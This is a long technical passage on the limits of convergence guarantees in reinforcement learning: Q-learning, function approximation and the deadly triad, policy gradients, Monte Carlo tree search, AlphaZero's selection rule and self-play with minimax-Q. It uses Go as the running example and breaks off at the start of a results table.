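Q-learning needs more samples than the best methods. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, proved that the number it needs grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ) instead of the third, and constructed a problem with four states and two actions where this happens. At γ = 0.99, the extra power is a factor of 100. They attribute the inefficiency to overestimation, since taking the maximum over noisy value estimates tends to select ones that are too high.

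Earlier results also show that the convergence theorem gives little information about speed. With step sizes of $1/t$, the known guarantee contains a factor of $2^{1/(1-\gamma)}$, which is about $10^{30}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. Step sizes of $1/(1+(1-\gamma)t)$ avoid that factor. Both sequences satisfy the theorem's conditions, so a program using either one converges in the limit.

All these bounds have to cover the hardest problem of a given size, so a particular problem may need far fewer samples. Q-learning solved the column of five squares in four episodes, but Zurek and Chen's upper bound for a problem that small is billions of samples.

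### The size of Go

A 19-by-19 board has about $2 \times 10^{170}$ legal positions, meaning arrangements in which every chain of stones is next to at least one empty point. These are only about 1.2% of all possible arrangements. According to MathWorld, John Tromp determined the exact number in January 2016. Treating rotations and reflections as the same position divides the count by at most eight, which still leaves more than $10^{169}$.

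With around a hundred legal moves in a typical Go position, a Q-learning table would need roughly $10^{172}$ entries. If each of the $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe were a computer that had made $10^{18}$ updates a second since the Big Bang, together they would have made about $4 \times 10^{115}$ updates by now. Trying every move in every position just once would take more than $10^{56}$ times as many, and the theorem requires infinitely many trials of each.

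Those figures treat the arrangement of stones as the whole state, apart from whose turn it is. This is nearly right under the simple ko rule, because the state only needs to add the one point, if any, where the rule forbids an immediate recapture. Under superko, the legal moves can depend on every earlier position, so the same arrangement may need different table entries depending on how the game reached it. According to American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp and the Big Numbers of Go* (2016), the number of possible games exceeds a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by $10^{100}$ zeros. Many of those games differ in ways that don't affect the legal moves, but a table that had to distinguish even a small share of them would be far larger than the one above.

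The obstacle in Go is the number of positions, not noise. The rules are public and involve no chance, so one trial is enough to reveal a move's immediate result. Only the opponent's choices can be random. The factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the sample bounds comes from averaging out noise, so it disappears when there is none.

Go is also far more regular than the worst-case problems behind the lower bounds, since similar positions often have similar values. But a program can use this regularity only if it stops storing a separate value for each position, and Thrun and Schwartz warned in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (1993) that the convergence results apply only when values are stored exactly.

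## What is left of the guarantees when a neural network replaces the table?

The proof that Q-learning converges relies on a table, so it doesn't apply to a network, whose estimates all share the same adjustable numbers.

Most proofs about replacing the table cover a linear function, which is simpler than a neural network. The programmer chooses some features, which are numbers describing each state, and the program learns one weight per feature. The estimated value of a state is the weighted sum of its features. A neural network can represent any linear function, so a problem that makes learning fail with linear functions may also affect networks. A guarantee proved for linear functions doesn't automatically hold for networks, because a network also changes its features as it learns.

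### A correction that makes the error worse

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses a two-state example that John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy devised in the 1990s to show what can go wrong. State A always leads to state B, and every reward is zero, so the true value of both states is zero. The program has a single weight, $w$, and estimates the value of A as $w$ and the value of B as $2w$. Both estimates are right when $w = 0$, so the function can express the correct answer.

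Suppose that $w$ starts at 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99, the step size is 0.1, and the program updates only state A. The target for A is the reward of 0 plus 0.99 times B's estimate of 2, or 1.98. A's estimate of 1 looks too low by 0.98, so the program raises $w$ to 1.098. But this also raises B's estimate to 2.196 and the next target to 2.174, so the gap grows from 0.98 to 1.076.

| Updates | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Target for A |
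|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1.098 | 2.196 | 2.174 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 107 | 214 | 212 |
| 100 | 11,500 | 23,000 | 22,700 |

Each update multiplies $w$ by $1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)$, where α is the step size, so the estimates grow without limit whenever γ is above 1/2. In a table, A's entry would approach 1.98, and it would fall to zero once the program also corrected B's entry.

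Updating B pulls $w$ back down. Suppose B leads back to itself nine times in ten and otherwise ends the episode. A program that learns from whole episodes then visits B ten times, on average, for each visit to A, and $w$ shrinks to zero. If the program instead updates A and B equally often, $w$ still grows without limit because B is updated too rarely.

### The deadly triad

The divergence in this example comes from combining three things. The first is function approximation, which ties the two estimates together. The second is bootstrapping, which means learning from one's own estimates, as when the target for A includes the estimate for B. The third is off-policy learning, which means learning about a policy from data that don't match how often it visits each state, for instance because a different policy produced them. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook,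 named this combination the deadly triad.

The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* give the rule of thumb as "Any two are OK, but not all three", and removing any one ingredient does fix the two-state example. A table gives each state its own estimate. Using the actual total reward, which is always 0, as the target steadily lowers $w$, and so does learning from whole episodes.

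Q-learning with a neural network has all three. Its targets use the network's own estimates and assume that the program will take the best-looking next action, even when the program is exploring. Programs also often reuse stored experience from older policies. A common remedy is a target network, an older copy of the network that supplies the targets and stays fixed for thousands of steps at a time. This slows the feedback, but in the two-state example $w$ still diverges. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, still calls bootstrapping with a moving neural approximator "the central difficulty" of deep Q-learning.

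AlphaGo's value network escaped this problem, because it learned from the results of finished games rather than from its own estimates.

### Why the contraction can fail

The convergence proof for a table depends on the Bellman operator, which replaces every estimate with its expected target and so multiplies the largest error by at most γ. A program with few weights usually can't store all those targets exactly, so it stores the closest function it can express. This extra step, called a projection, can increase the largest error again.

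In the two-state example with $w = 1$, the estimates are 1 and 2, so the largest error is 2. The expected targets are 1.98 for A and 0.99 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.782 for B, which reduces the largest error to 1.98, as the theory guarantees. But the program can't represent both targets, because its estimate for B is always twice its estimate for A. If both states count equally, the least-squares fit is $w = 1.109$, which gives estimates of 1.109 and 2.218. The largest error is now 2.218, and it grows by another 11% each time the program computes new targets and refits. If B counts ten times as much as A, to match how often the program visits it, the fit is $w = 0.918$ and the errors shrink.

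Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that temporal-difference learning converges when the value estimate is a linear function of features. The method estimates the values of one fixed policy by moving each state's estimate towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. They measure error as an average of squares, weighted by how often the policy visits each state. By this measure, the Bellman step for a fixed policy is still a contraction, and projecting the result onto the nearest function the features can express can't increase the error. The two steps together are therefore a contraction, and the weights converge with probability 1, provided that no feature is redundant, the policy keeps returning to every state, and the step sizes shrink suitably.

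The limit need not be the best function that the program can express. Its error can be up to

$$\frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

times the smallest possible error, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1 that determines how much the targets rely on actual later rewards instead of the program's own estimates. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 100 at λ = 0, about 2 at λ = 0.99, and 1 at λ = 1, where there is no bootstrapping at all.

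Both main conditions matter. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that for any sampling frequencies other than the policy's own, the method diverges on some problem. They also found a nonlinear function that makes the method diverge even on the policy's own data. They called that function "somewhat contrived" and left open whether an ordinary neural network could do the same.

Even where the theorem holds, it covers only evaluating a policy. To find an optimal policy, the program has to keep changing the policy it evaluates.

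### Q-learning with no solution, or with two

If Q-learning with linear features converges, it converges to weights that its updates leave unchanged on average. These weights are solutions of the projected Bellman equation. In *The Projected Bellman Equation in Reinforcement Learning*, Meyn noted that nobody knew whether the equation had a solution outside very special cases. He proved that it does if the program explores only a little and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best, and that the weights then stay within fixed limits. It remained unknown whether the weights converge.

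Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, showed that Q-learning can go wrong even with only one weight, θ. In their example, the program chooses between two actions by flipping a coin, regardless of its current estimates. The sign of θ determines which action looks better, so the average change in θ follows one formula when θ is positive and another when it is negative.

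For example, suppose the average change in θ is proportional to −1 − 0.5θ when θ is zero or above, and to −1 + 0.2θ when it is below zero. The first formula gives zero only at θ = −2 and the second only at θ = 5. Neither value is in the range where its formula applies, so there is no solution and θ falls for ever. If we replace −1 with +1 in both formulas, there are two solutions, at 2 and −5, but θ still falls towards minus infinity if it starts below −5. In Mehta and Meyn's own example, changing the cost of one action from 10 to −10 turned a problem with two solutions into one with none.

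Exploring only a little prevents this runaway. Mehta and Meyn proved that, with a single weight, θ then converges to one of finitely many solutions. But they also found a two-weight problem where one solution is right and another is badly wrong, even though the features are ideal.

This problem has two states and two actions, and the aim is to keep costs low. The first feature is the true optimal value function, so the correct weights are 1 and 0. The second feature is the optimal value function of a different problem, whose costs match the real ones only for the actions that are optimal in that different problem. A program with weights close to 0 and 1 takes those actions almost all the time, so nearly all the data it collects are consistent with its estimates. Mehta and Meyn ran Q-learning 500 times from a starting point chosen to lie between the two solutions, and the runs split roughly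 equally between them. Their published costs and probabilities imply that the wrong policy costs 6.56 from the first state, compared with 2.92 for the optimal one.

In this problem, completely random exploration would have led to the right solution. But choosing actions at random left the one-weight example with no solution, so neither way of exploring is safe in general.

### Choices that no single policy can combine

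Q-learning can also converge to a worse policy than the best one its features can express. In *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (2018), Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier traced this to what they call delusional bias.

Their example has four states in a row. Going forward leads to the next state, except from the fourth, where it ends the episode with a reward of 2. The other action, exit, ends the episode without a reward in every state but the first. In the first state, exit gives a reward of 0.3 and has a 10% chance of jumping to the fourth state instead of ending the episode. The best policy is always to go forward, which is worth 2.

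The features make this impossible. One weight, θ₁, determines the estimates for going forward in the second and third states, which are 0.8θ₁ and −θ₁, while the estimate for exiting is 0 in both. Going forward could have the higher estimate in both states only if θ₁ were positive and negative at once. The best policy the program can express exits from the first state and goes forward if it lands in the fourth, and this policy is worth 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. But when half of the actions during training are random, Q-learning settles on a policy that exits from both the first and fourth states and is worth only 0.3.

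The trouble is that each target uses the highest estimate in the next state, even if no single set of weights would let the program make both choices. If going forward looks good in the third state, the target for going forward in the second state is high. Moving towards that target pushes θ₁ up, which makes going forward in the third state look worse. The updates work against each other, and θ₁ ends up at a compromise that is too weak to produce the better policy.

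Lu and colleagues proved that a modified algorithm, which keeps track of which choices can go together, finds the best expressible policy. A larger network can express more combinations, but they showed that any network of fixed size has some set of choices it can't combine. For a game as large as Go, the best policy a given network can express may also be far from optimal.

### What a small error permits

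Suppose that training does go well and produces values close to the optimal ones. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, calculated how good the resulting policy must be. If every state's estimate is within ε of its optimal value, and the program always takes the action that looks best, its loss compared with an optimal policy is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

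To see why, suppose ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. The program may undervalue the state after the best action by 0.01 and overvalue the state after a worse action by 0.01. It can therefore choose an action that is worse by up to 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198. It can repeat this mistake at every step, so the discounted losses can add up to 0.0198 / (1 − 0.99) = 1.98.

The range between a certain win (+1) and a certain loss (−1) is only 2, so the bound rules out almost nothing, even though a network with an error of 0.01 everywhere would be extremely accurate for a game like Go. The formula covers the worst case, and the course notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* describe it as probably loose.

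For Go we can give a stronger guarantee than the general formula does. With no discounting and no draws, every position is worth either +1 or −1. If the error were below 1 in every position, the estimates would be positive for all won positions and negative for all lost ones. A program that always moved to the position with the best estimate would then play perfectly.

The guarantee requires the network to be accurate in every position, but training only reduces its average error over the positions that come up. An opponent can steer the game towards positions where the network is still wrong.

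Singh and Yee also pointed out that nobody can calculate ε without knowing the optimal values. Still, ε is at most δ/(1 − γ), where δ is the largest change that one full Bellman update would make to any estimate. But with γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 this way requires δ to be below about 0.000005. Singh and Yee added that there were few theoretical guarantees that training would reach a small ε.

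### Good features can still need exponentially many samples

A network with excellent features does not always learn quickly. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, using a tree in which the learner chooses left or right at each level. Exactly one final state gives a reward of 1, and the others give 0. With 100 levels there are $2^{99}$ final states, about $6 \times 10^{29}$, and a learner without hints has to try a large share of them to find the reward.

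Du and colleagues then gave the learner features that can express the value function with a small error in every state. They assigned each state a random direction in a space with many dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular to each other. At each level, a linear function that points in the direction of the winning state is therefore near 1 at that state and near 0 at all the others. The number of dimensions only has to grow in proportion to the number of levels. But random directions contain no information about where the reward is, so the learner still needs exponentially many attempts, even though the problem involves no chance and the learner knows where every action leads.

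Zheng Wen and Van Roy showed earlier that a learner needs far fewer samples if the features can express the optimal values exactly and nothing in the problem is random. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, showed that the number of samples can again be exponential in either the number of features or the number of steps, even if only the final reward is random.

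These results rule out a general theorem that guarantees fast learning from accurate features alone. They don't show that Go is hard to learn, since Go is far more regular than a worst-case problem.

### Adjusting the policy directly

Policy gradient methods avoid the maximum in Q-learning's targets by adjusting the policy itself. In the version that theorists have studied most, the program stores a number $\theta_{s,a}$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$ and converts these numbers to probabilities with the softmax formula:

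$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\theta_{s,a}}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_{s,b}}}$$

It then changes every number in the direction that increases the expected total reward. That direction, the gradient, is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\; \pi(a \mid s)\; A(s,a)$$

where $d(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state $s$, and $A(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average choice there.

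Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that this method converges to the optimal value in every state. This was surprising in one respect, because the method could have got stuck at local maxima. But the theorem assumes a separate number for every state and action, exact gradients instead of estimates from experience, and a nonzero chance of starting in each state. It also requires a step size of at most (1 − γ)³/8, or about 0.0000001 when γ = 0.99.

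The formula also shows why convergence can be slow. The gradient for an action is proportional to the probability of taking it, so when a good action has a probability of one in a million, its gradient is scaled down by a factor of a million and the policy is slow to learn it. A gradient near zero can therefore mean either that the policy is nearly optimal or that it almost never tries the right action. In a related set-up with a chain of about 600 states, Agarwal and colleagues showed that the gradient can be below $10^{-71}$ while the policy is still far from optimal.

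*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that the remaining loss shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps. The constant multiplying $1/t$ depends on how small the probability of the best action becomes during training. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) found problems where that constant is enormous, even though each state has at most three actions and the policy starts by choosing among them equally.

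Their construction is a chain in which the program can't learn the right action in one state until it has learned it in earlier ones. In the meantime, the probability of the right action falls, and recovering from that drop takes even longer than the wait. The time needed for each main state is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed two states earlier. If an early state takes 1,000 steps, the state two further along takes about 32,000, and the state two after that takes about 5.6 million. After ten of these two-state stages, the number of steps is about $10^{173}$.

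A variant called the natural policy gradient rescales the updates so that learning is no longer slow for actions the policy rarely chooses. Agarwal and colleagues proved that it comes within ε of the optimum after at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ steps, regardless of the number of states. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that is two million steps. But every step requires the exact value of $A(s,a)$ for all the states that can occur, and computing these values for Go is as infeasible as filling in the table.

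Agarwal and colleagues also prove a guarantee for policies with fewer parameters than states. Its error bound includes the average approximation error multiplied by a mismatch factor, which is the largest ratio between how often an optimal policy visits a state and how often training starts from it. In a game with $10^{170}$ positions, that ratio can be extremely large.

### How often deep Q-learning diverges

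The divergence examples are small and deliberately awkward, so they may not reflect what happens in practice. Van Hasselt's team trained deep Q-learning programs on 57 Atari video games, with 336 combinations of settings per game and three runs of each, for a total of more than 57,000 runs. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used γ = 0.99, so all true values had to be between −100 and 100.

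The estimates did not grow without limit in any of the runs, but they often exceeded 100, which the team calls soft divergence. This happened in 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning. Many estimates rose above a million before returning to plausible levels. When the researchers added a second adjustable number to the two-state example, its estimates also grew at first and then fell to the correct value of zero.

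The parts of the deadly triad mostly had the expected effects. When plain Q-learning bootstrapped after a single step, 94% of runs showed soft divergence, compared with 21% when it used ten steps of actual rewards first. Target networks also made soft divergence much less common. Replaying surprising experiences more often, which moves the data further from what the current policy would produce, raised the rate for plain Q-learning from 52% to 77%.

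The researchers expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less, but with plain Q-learning the divergence rate rose from 53% for the smallest networks to 67% for the largest. The larger networks still played better. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) ran tests that could separate the sources of error, and found that large networks made learning more stable in many ways.

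These experiments are good evidence that value estimates rarely grow without limit, the worst failure in the theory, when the networks are ordinary ones. They are much weaker evidence about how well the programs play. Runs with soft divergence tended to score poorly, but some with estimates around 1,000 played reasonably well, presumably because the estimates still ranked the actions in roughly the right order. Estimates can also be stable while the policy is bad, as in the examples from Lu and colleagues and from Mehta and Meyn. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the best combination of settings in the Atari experiments scored 522% on Boxing, 15% on Ms. Pac-Man and 0% on Montezuma's Revenge. The runs were too short for the method to reach its best scores, but the low scores did not come from values growing without limit.

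## Does searching ahead before each move restore the guarantee?

Searching ahead would restore the guarantee if computing time were unlimited. A search that followed every line of play to the end of the game would find a perfect move however bad the network's estimates were. For most of a Go game, such a search would take too long, so in practice the search has to stop early and the result depends on how good its choice is at that point.

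### How Monte Carlo tree search works

The program keeps a tree of positions, with the current position at the root, and grows it by running many simulations. Each simulation has four phases:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the program follows one move after another through the tree, choosing each by a formula, until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet.
2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree.
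3. Evaluation: it estimates who will win from there. Early programs played random moves to the end of the game, while AlphaZero uses its value network.
4. Backing up: it includes the estimate in the running average of every position it passed through, and raises their visit counts by one.

The best-known selection formula is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006). In position $s$, the program selects the move $a$ with the highest total of

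$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the simulations that included move $a$ from position $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the position, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the program has tried the move there. The second term is a bonus for rarely tried moves, scaled by the constant $c$. On the opponent's turns, the program reverses the sign of the results, so it selects replies that are good for the opponent.

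Suppose a position has had 100 visits and $c$ is 1.

| Move | Tries | Average result | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| B | 25 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| C | 5 | −0.20 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

The program selects C, despite its poor average, because it has tried C only five times. If this simulation ends in a loss (−1), C's average falls to −0.33 and its total to 0.54, and the next simulation selects B. If the search stopped now, the program would play A, which has the highest average and the most tries.

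A position's average can be far from its true value. Suppose the opponent has two replies, one winning and one losing. The position is lost for the program, so its true value is −1, but if the simulations divide evenly between the replies, the average is 0. The selection formula gradually corrects this by sending a larger share of the simulations to the winning reply. Once that reply has received 990 out of 1,000 simulations, the average is −0.98.

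### The convergence theorem and its repair

Kocsis and Szepesvári's main theorem states that the probability of choosing a wrong move at the root falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. UCT never permanently stops trying any move, because the bonus for a neglected move rises with $\ln N(s)$ until the program tries it again. The paper omitted most of the proofs for lack of space, and the full version turned out to have a gap.

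Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, explained what was wrong. The formula comes from the mathematical problem of finding which of several slot machines pays best. If the odds are fixed and every play is independent, large errors in the averages become exponentially rare, and the logarithmic bonus relies on this. But in a tree, a move's results come from the search beneath it, which keeps changing its choices in response to earlier results. The original proof used a lemma that doesn't apply here because it requires independence.

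Shah and colleagues repaired the theorem by using a larger bonus, proportional to $N(s)^{1/4}/N(s,a)^{1/2}$. For a move with 100 tries out of 10,000, this is 1 before multiplying by a constant, compared with 0.30 for the logarithmic version. For a search of fixed depth $H$ with $n$ simulations, they proved that the expected estimate at the root differs from the optimal value by at most

$$\gamma^H \varepsilon_0 + O(n^{-1/2})$$

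where $\varepsilon_0$ is the largest error in the value estimates at the bottom of the tree. The second term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many simulations halve it. The first term shrinks only if the search goes deeper, and even then slowly. With γ = 0.99, looking ten moves ahead removes less than 10% of the worst-case error. The theorem requires γ to be below 1. In Go it is normally 1, and then looking ahead doesn't reduce the worst-case error at all until the search reaches finished games.

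The $O$ notation also hides a constant that depends on the gap in value between the best move and the second best. Cömer, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions*, extended the result to moves with random outcomes. They note that one needs an estimate of this gap to set the bonus correctly and to work out how many simulations are enough, but nobody has such an estimate for a hard Go position.

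Shah and colleagues also proved a guarantee for search combined with learning, which is closer to what AlphaZero does. Their method picks states at random, searches from each one using the current value estimates, and then re-estimates every state's value as the average of the search results near it. It repeats this until the estimates are accurate enough. To bring the expected largest error below $\varepsilon$, it needs roughly $\varepsilon^{-(d+4)}$ samples, where $d$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. No method can do much better on the hardest problems, which need about $\varepsilon^{-(d+2)}$ samples.

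This guarantee assumes a single decision-maker, finitely many actions with predictable outcomes, discounted rewards within fixed limits, and states that are points in a $d$-dimensional cube. It also assumes that nearby states have similar optimal values. The guarantee is poorly suited to Go. If each of the 361 points on the board counts as a dimension, even ε = 0.5 gives a factor of $2^{365}$, or about $10^{110}$. A single stone can also determine whether a large group lives, so two boards that differ at one point can have opposite values. AlphaZero also uses a neural network, which the theorem does not cover.

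### How long convergence can take

Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on random game trees with $B$ moves per turn and $D$ turns. UCT needed on the order of $B^{D/2}$ simulations to find the right move reliably, about the same as alpha–beta search, the standard exact method. This is far fewer than the $B^D$ lines in the tree, but with the same scaling, a game as large as Go would need about $10^{180}$ simulations.

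Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a much worse case. In a version with 20 steps, a single player decides at each step whether to stop or continue. Stopping at the first step gives a reward of 0.95, stopping at the second gives 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing all 20 times gives a reward of 1. Until the search reaches the very end, continuing always looks worse than stopping, so UCT continues only when the exploration bonus outweighs the lower average.

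If a step in this chain needs $n$ visits before the search reaches the end, the step before it needs at least $e^{n/800}$ visits. For $n$ = 10,000 that is about 270,000, and one step further back it is more than $10^{145}$. The required time grows as a tower of exponentials ($e$ to the power of $e$ to the power of $e$, and so on) whose height increases with the length of the chain.

In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, Orseau and Munos (2024) fixed an oversight in the proof and adapted it to the selection rule of AlphaGo and AlphaZero. If the program initially ranks stopping and continuing equally, that rule needs more than $10^{200}$ simulations for the 20-step chain. A tree with two choices at each of 20 steps has only about a million endings, so a program that tried them all would finish almost immediately.

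The example is less worrying for Go than it looks. Orseau and Munos point out that the bound wouldn't apply to a program that never revisited a finished line. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, add that a win in a two-player game can't be hidden in a single line like this, because a forced win must include an answer to every reply.

But Nguyen and Ramanujan found a different problem. They generated artificial two-player games, 50 turns deep, and controlled how often a wrong move would give up a win. When every won position had exactly one winning move, more search made UCT's choices worse, whatever the other settings. When about half of the other moves also kept the win, the effect almost disappeared. The cause is probably that UCT averages the results that follow each move. In games with only one winning move per won position, the share of won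 positions several turns later is nearly the same after a good move as after a bad one, so the averages barely differ. Nguyen and Ramanujan haven't shown that this happens in chess or Go, but it is compatible with the convergence theorem, which allows the choice to get worse for a long time before it gets better.

### AlphaZero's selection rule

AlphaZero selects the move with the highest total of

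$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy network gives the move, and $Q(s,a)$ now averages the value network's estimates. UCT has to try every legal move once before it can compare them. AlphaZero's rule lets the program ignore most of them and look much deeper into the rest, but it may never examine a good move that the network ranks very low.

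Suppose that $c$ is 2 and the best-looking move is ahead of an untried one by 0.2. The untried move gets its first visit when $2P\sqrt{N}$ reaches about 0.2. If the network gives it a probability $P$ of 0.1%, this takes about 10,000 visits to the position, and at 0.01% it takes about a million. The same applies to the opponent's replies. If the refutation of a move begins with a reply at 0.01%, and the program visits the position after that move only 100,000 times, it will probably never find the refutation. A refutation that needs two such replies is far harder to find, because the search has to visit the first one about a million times before it tries the second.

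Even strong networks rank some winning moves low. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess program modelled on AlphaZero, using 8,648 puzzles where the middle layers of the policy network favoured the winning move but the final output did not. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of the puzzles, and the network's top choice was usually a quiet move. In 97% of the puzzles, however, the program's value estimate rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the policy network's choice. A little search could correct the mistake in these cases, as long as it visits the winning move.

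Looking ahead can make play worse when the program runs very few simulations. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three moves worth 0, 0 and 1, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Choosing at random with these probabilities scores 0.2 on average. A program that examines only the two most probable moves and picks the better one scores 0. Danihelka and colleagues avoid this by choosing partly at random which moves to examine. They proved that their method does at least as well as the network on average, provided that the program evaluates the moves it examines correctly.

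Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, found a neat way to describe the compromise in AlphaZero's search. The shares of visits that the moves receive closely follow the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(s,a) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P,\pi), \qquad \lambda \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

The first part favours moves that have done well in the search. The second part penalises $\pi$ for departing from the network's probabilities, as measured by KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Adding such a penalty is called regularisation. Here the penalty's weight falls from about $c/10$ at 100 visits to $c/100$ at 10,000.

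This helps explain why the search usually improves on the network's own policy, and why AlphaZero can train its network to imitate the search. But the formula takes the values $Q$ as given. If they are wrong because the search has missed a refutation, a policy that maximises the formula exactly will still favour the losing move.

### Traps

This kind of search is most at risk in positions where a move looks good on average but one narrow line refutes it. Suppose the opponent has 20 replies, of which one wins and 19 lose. If the program has tried them all equally often, the average is 0.9 in its favour, although the position is lost. If the winning reply works only when several exact moves follow, even that reply looks bad for the opponent until the search finds those moves.

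Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, looked for such traps in chess. In a level-$k$ trap, the opponent can force a win within $k$ moves. They took positions from grandmaster games after 47 moves, counting both sides, and in about 12% of them the player could fall into a trap of level 5 or less. They then gave UCT about as much search as an exhaustive method needs to detect each trap. The true value of every trap move was −1, a loss.

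| Trap level | UCT's estimate for its preferred move | UCT's estimate for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT still rated another move higher in each of these four positions, but at levels 5 and 7 its ratings of the two moves were nearly equal. Even when the search started inside a trap of level 5 or more and did ten times as much work as the exhaustive method needed, its estimate typically stayed above −0.15. UCT was searching the wrong positions. In a level-7 trap, it spent nearly 95% of its time on positions deeper than the forced win, following lines that looked promising.

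In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2010), the same team placed forced wins in artificial game trees and found that the time UCT needed grew exponentially with the depth of the critical choices.

Those programs had no neural networks, and AlphaZero's later success at chess suggests that a good network helps the search avoid most traps. But losing a single large group can decide a Go game, and opponents have beaten KataGo by capturing one, even when it searched a very large number of positions before each move. Ramanujan and colleagues had earlier thought such traps unlikely in Go, where the winner depends on territory across the whole board rather than the capture of one piece.

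## Does learning by self-play lead to unbeatable play?

In theory, self-play can lead to unbeatable play if the program stores its values in a table and keeps trying every move in every position. AlphaZero and KataGo do neither. They learn mostly from positions that come up when two copies of the same program play each other, so they can still make mistakes in other kinds of positions after training.

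### When the opponent learns too

Self-play violates the Q-learning theorem's condition that the environment stay fixed, because the opponent changes whenever it learns. A move that won against the old version may lose against the new one, so its table entry has no fixed value to converge to. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, pointed out that the standard theory doesn't allow for a second learner and proposed an algorithm that does.

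This algorithm, minimax-Q, keeps an entry for every combination of state, own action $a$ and opponent's action $o$:

$$Q(s,a,o) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,o) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here $V(s')$ is the most the program can guarantee from the next state, whatever the opponent does. In a turn-based game, this is the highest entry when it is the program's turn and the lowest when it is the opponent's. When both players move at once, the program may have to choose its move at random to get the best guarantee, which makes $V(s')$ harder to calculate.

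Because minimax-Q's target assumes the most damaging reply, its correct values don't depend on the opponent. In the earlier stone game, Q-learning rated both moves from a heap of four as certain wins against a beginner who always takes one stone. Minimax-Q's correct value for leaving two stones is −1, because an opponent could take both, but it learns this only if the opponent sometimes does. Against the beginner, the entry for that reply stays at its starting value of 0, and both moves from four stones end up with a value of 0. If the opponent takes both stones even occasionally, the entry falls towards −1, and the rarity of the reply affects only how long the learning takes. Q-learning's values, by contrast, barely change when the reply is rare.

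Littman had no convergence proof in 1994. *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (Littman and Szepesvári, 1996) supplied one. The contraction argument for Q-learning still works because taking a minimum, like taking a maximum, can't increase the largest error. The conditions are much the same as for Q-learning, except that the discount factor must be below 1 and every pair of moves in every state needs infinitely many updates. Discounting is harmless in Go because it makes quick wins worth more than slow ones but keeps every win positive and every loss negative. The table is still far too large to be practical.

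### A frozen policy against a trained challenger

Littman tested minimax-Q on a simple soccer game played on a four-by-five grid, in which both players choose their moves at the same time. He trained two policies with minimax-Q and two with Q-learning, each for a million steps. For each algorithm, he trained one policy against a random player and the other against a second learner using the same algorithm. He then froze each policy and trained a new opponent, the challenger, to beat it.

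| Algorithm and training opponent | Wins against random player | Wins against hand-built player | Wins against challenger |
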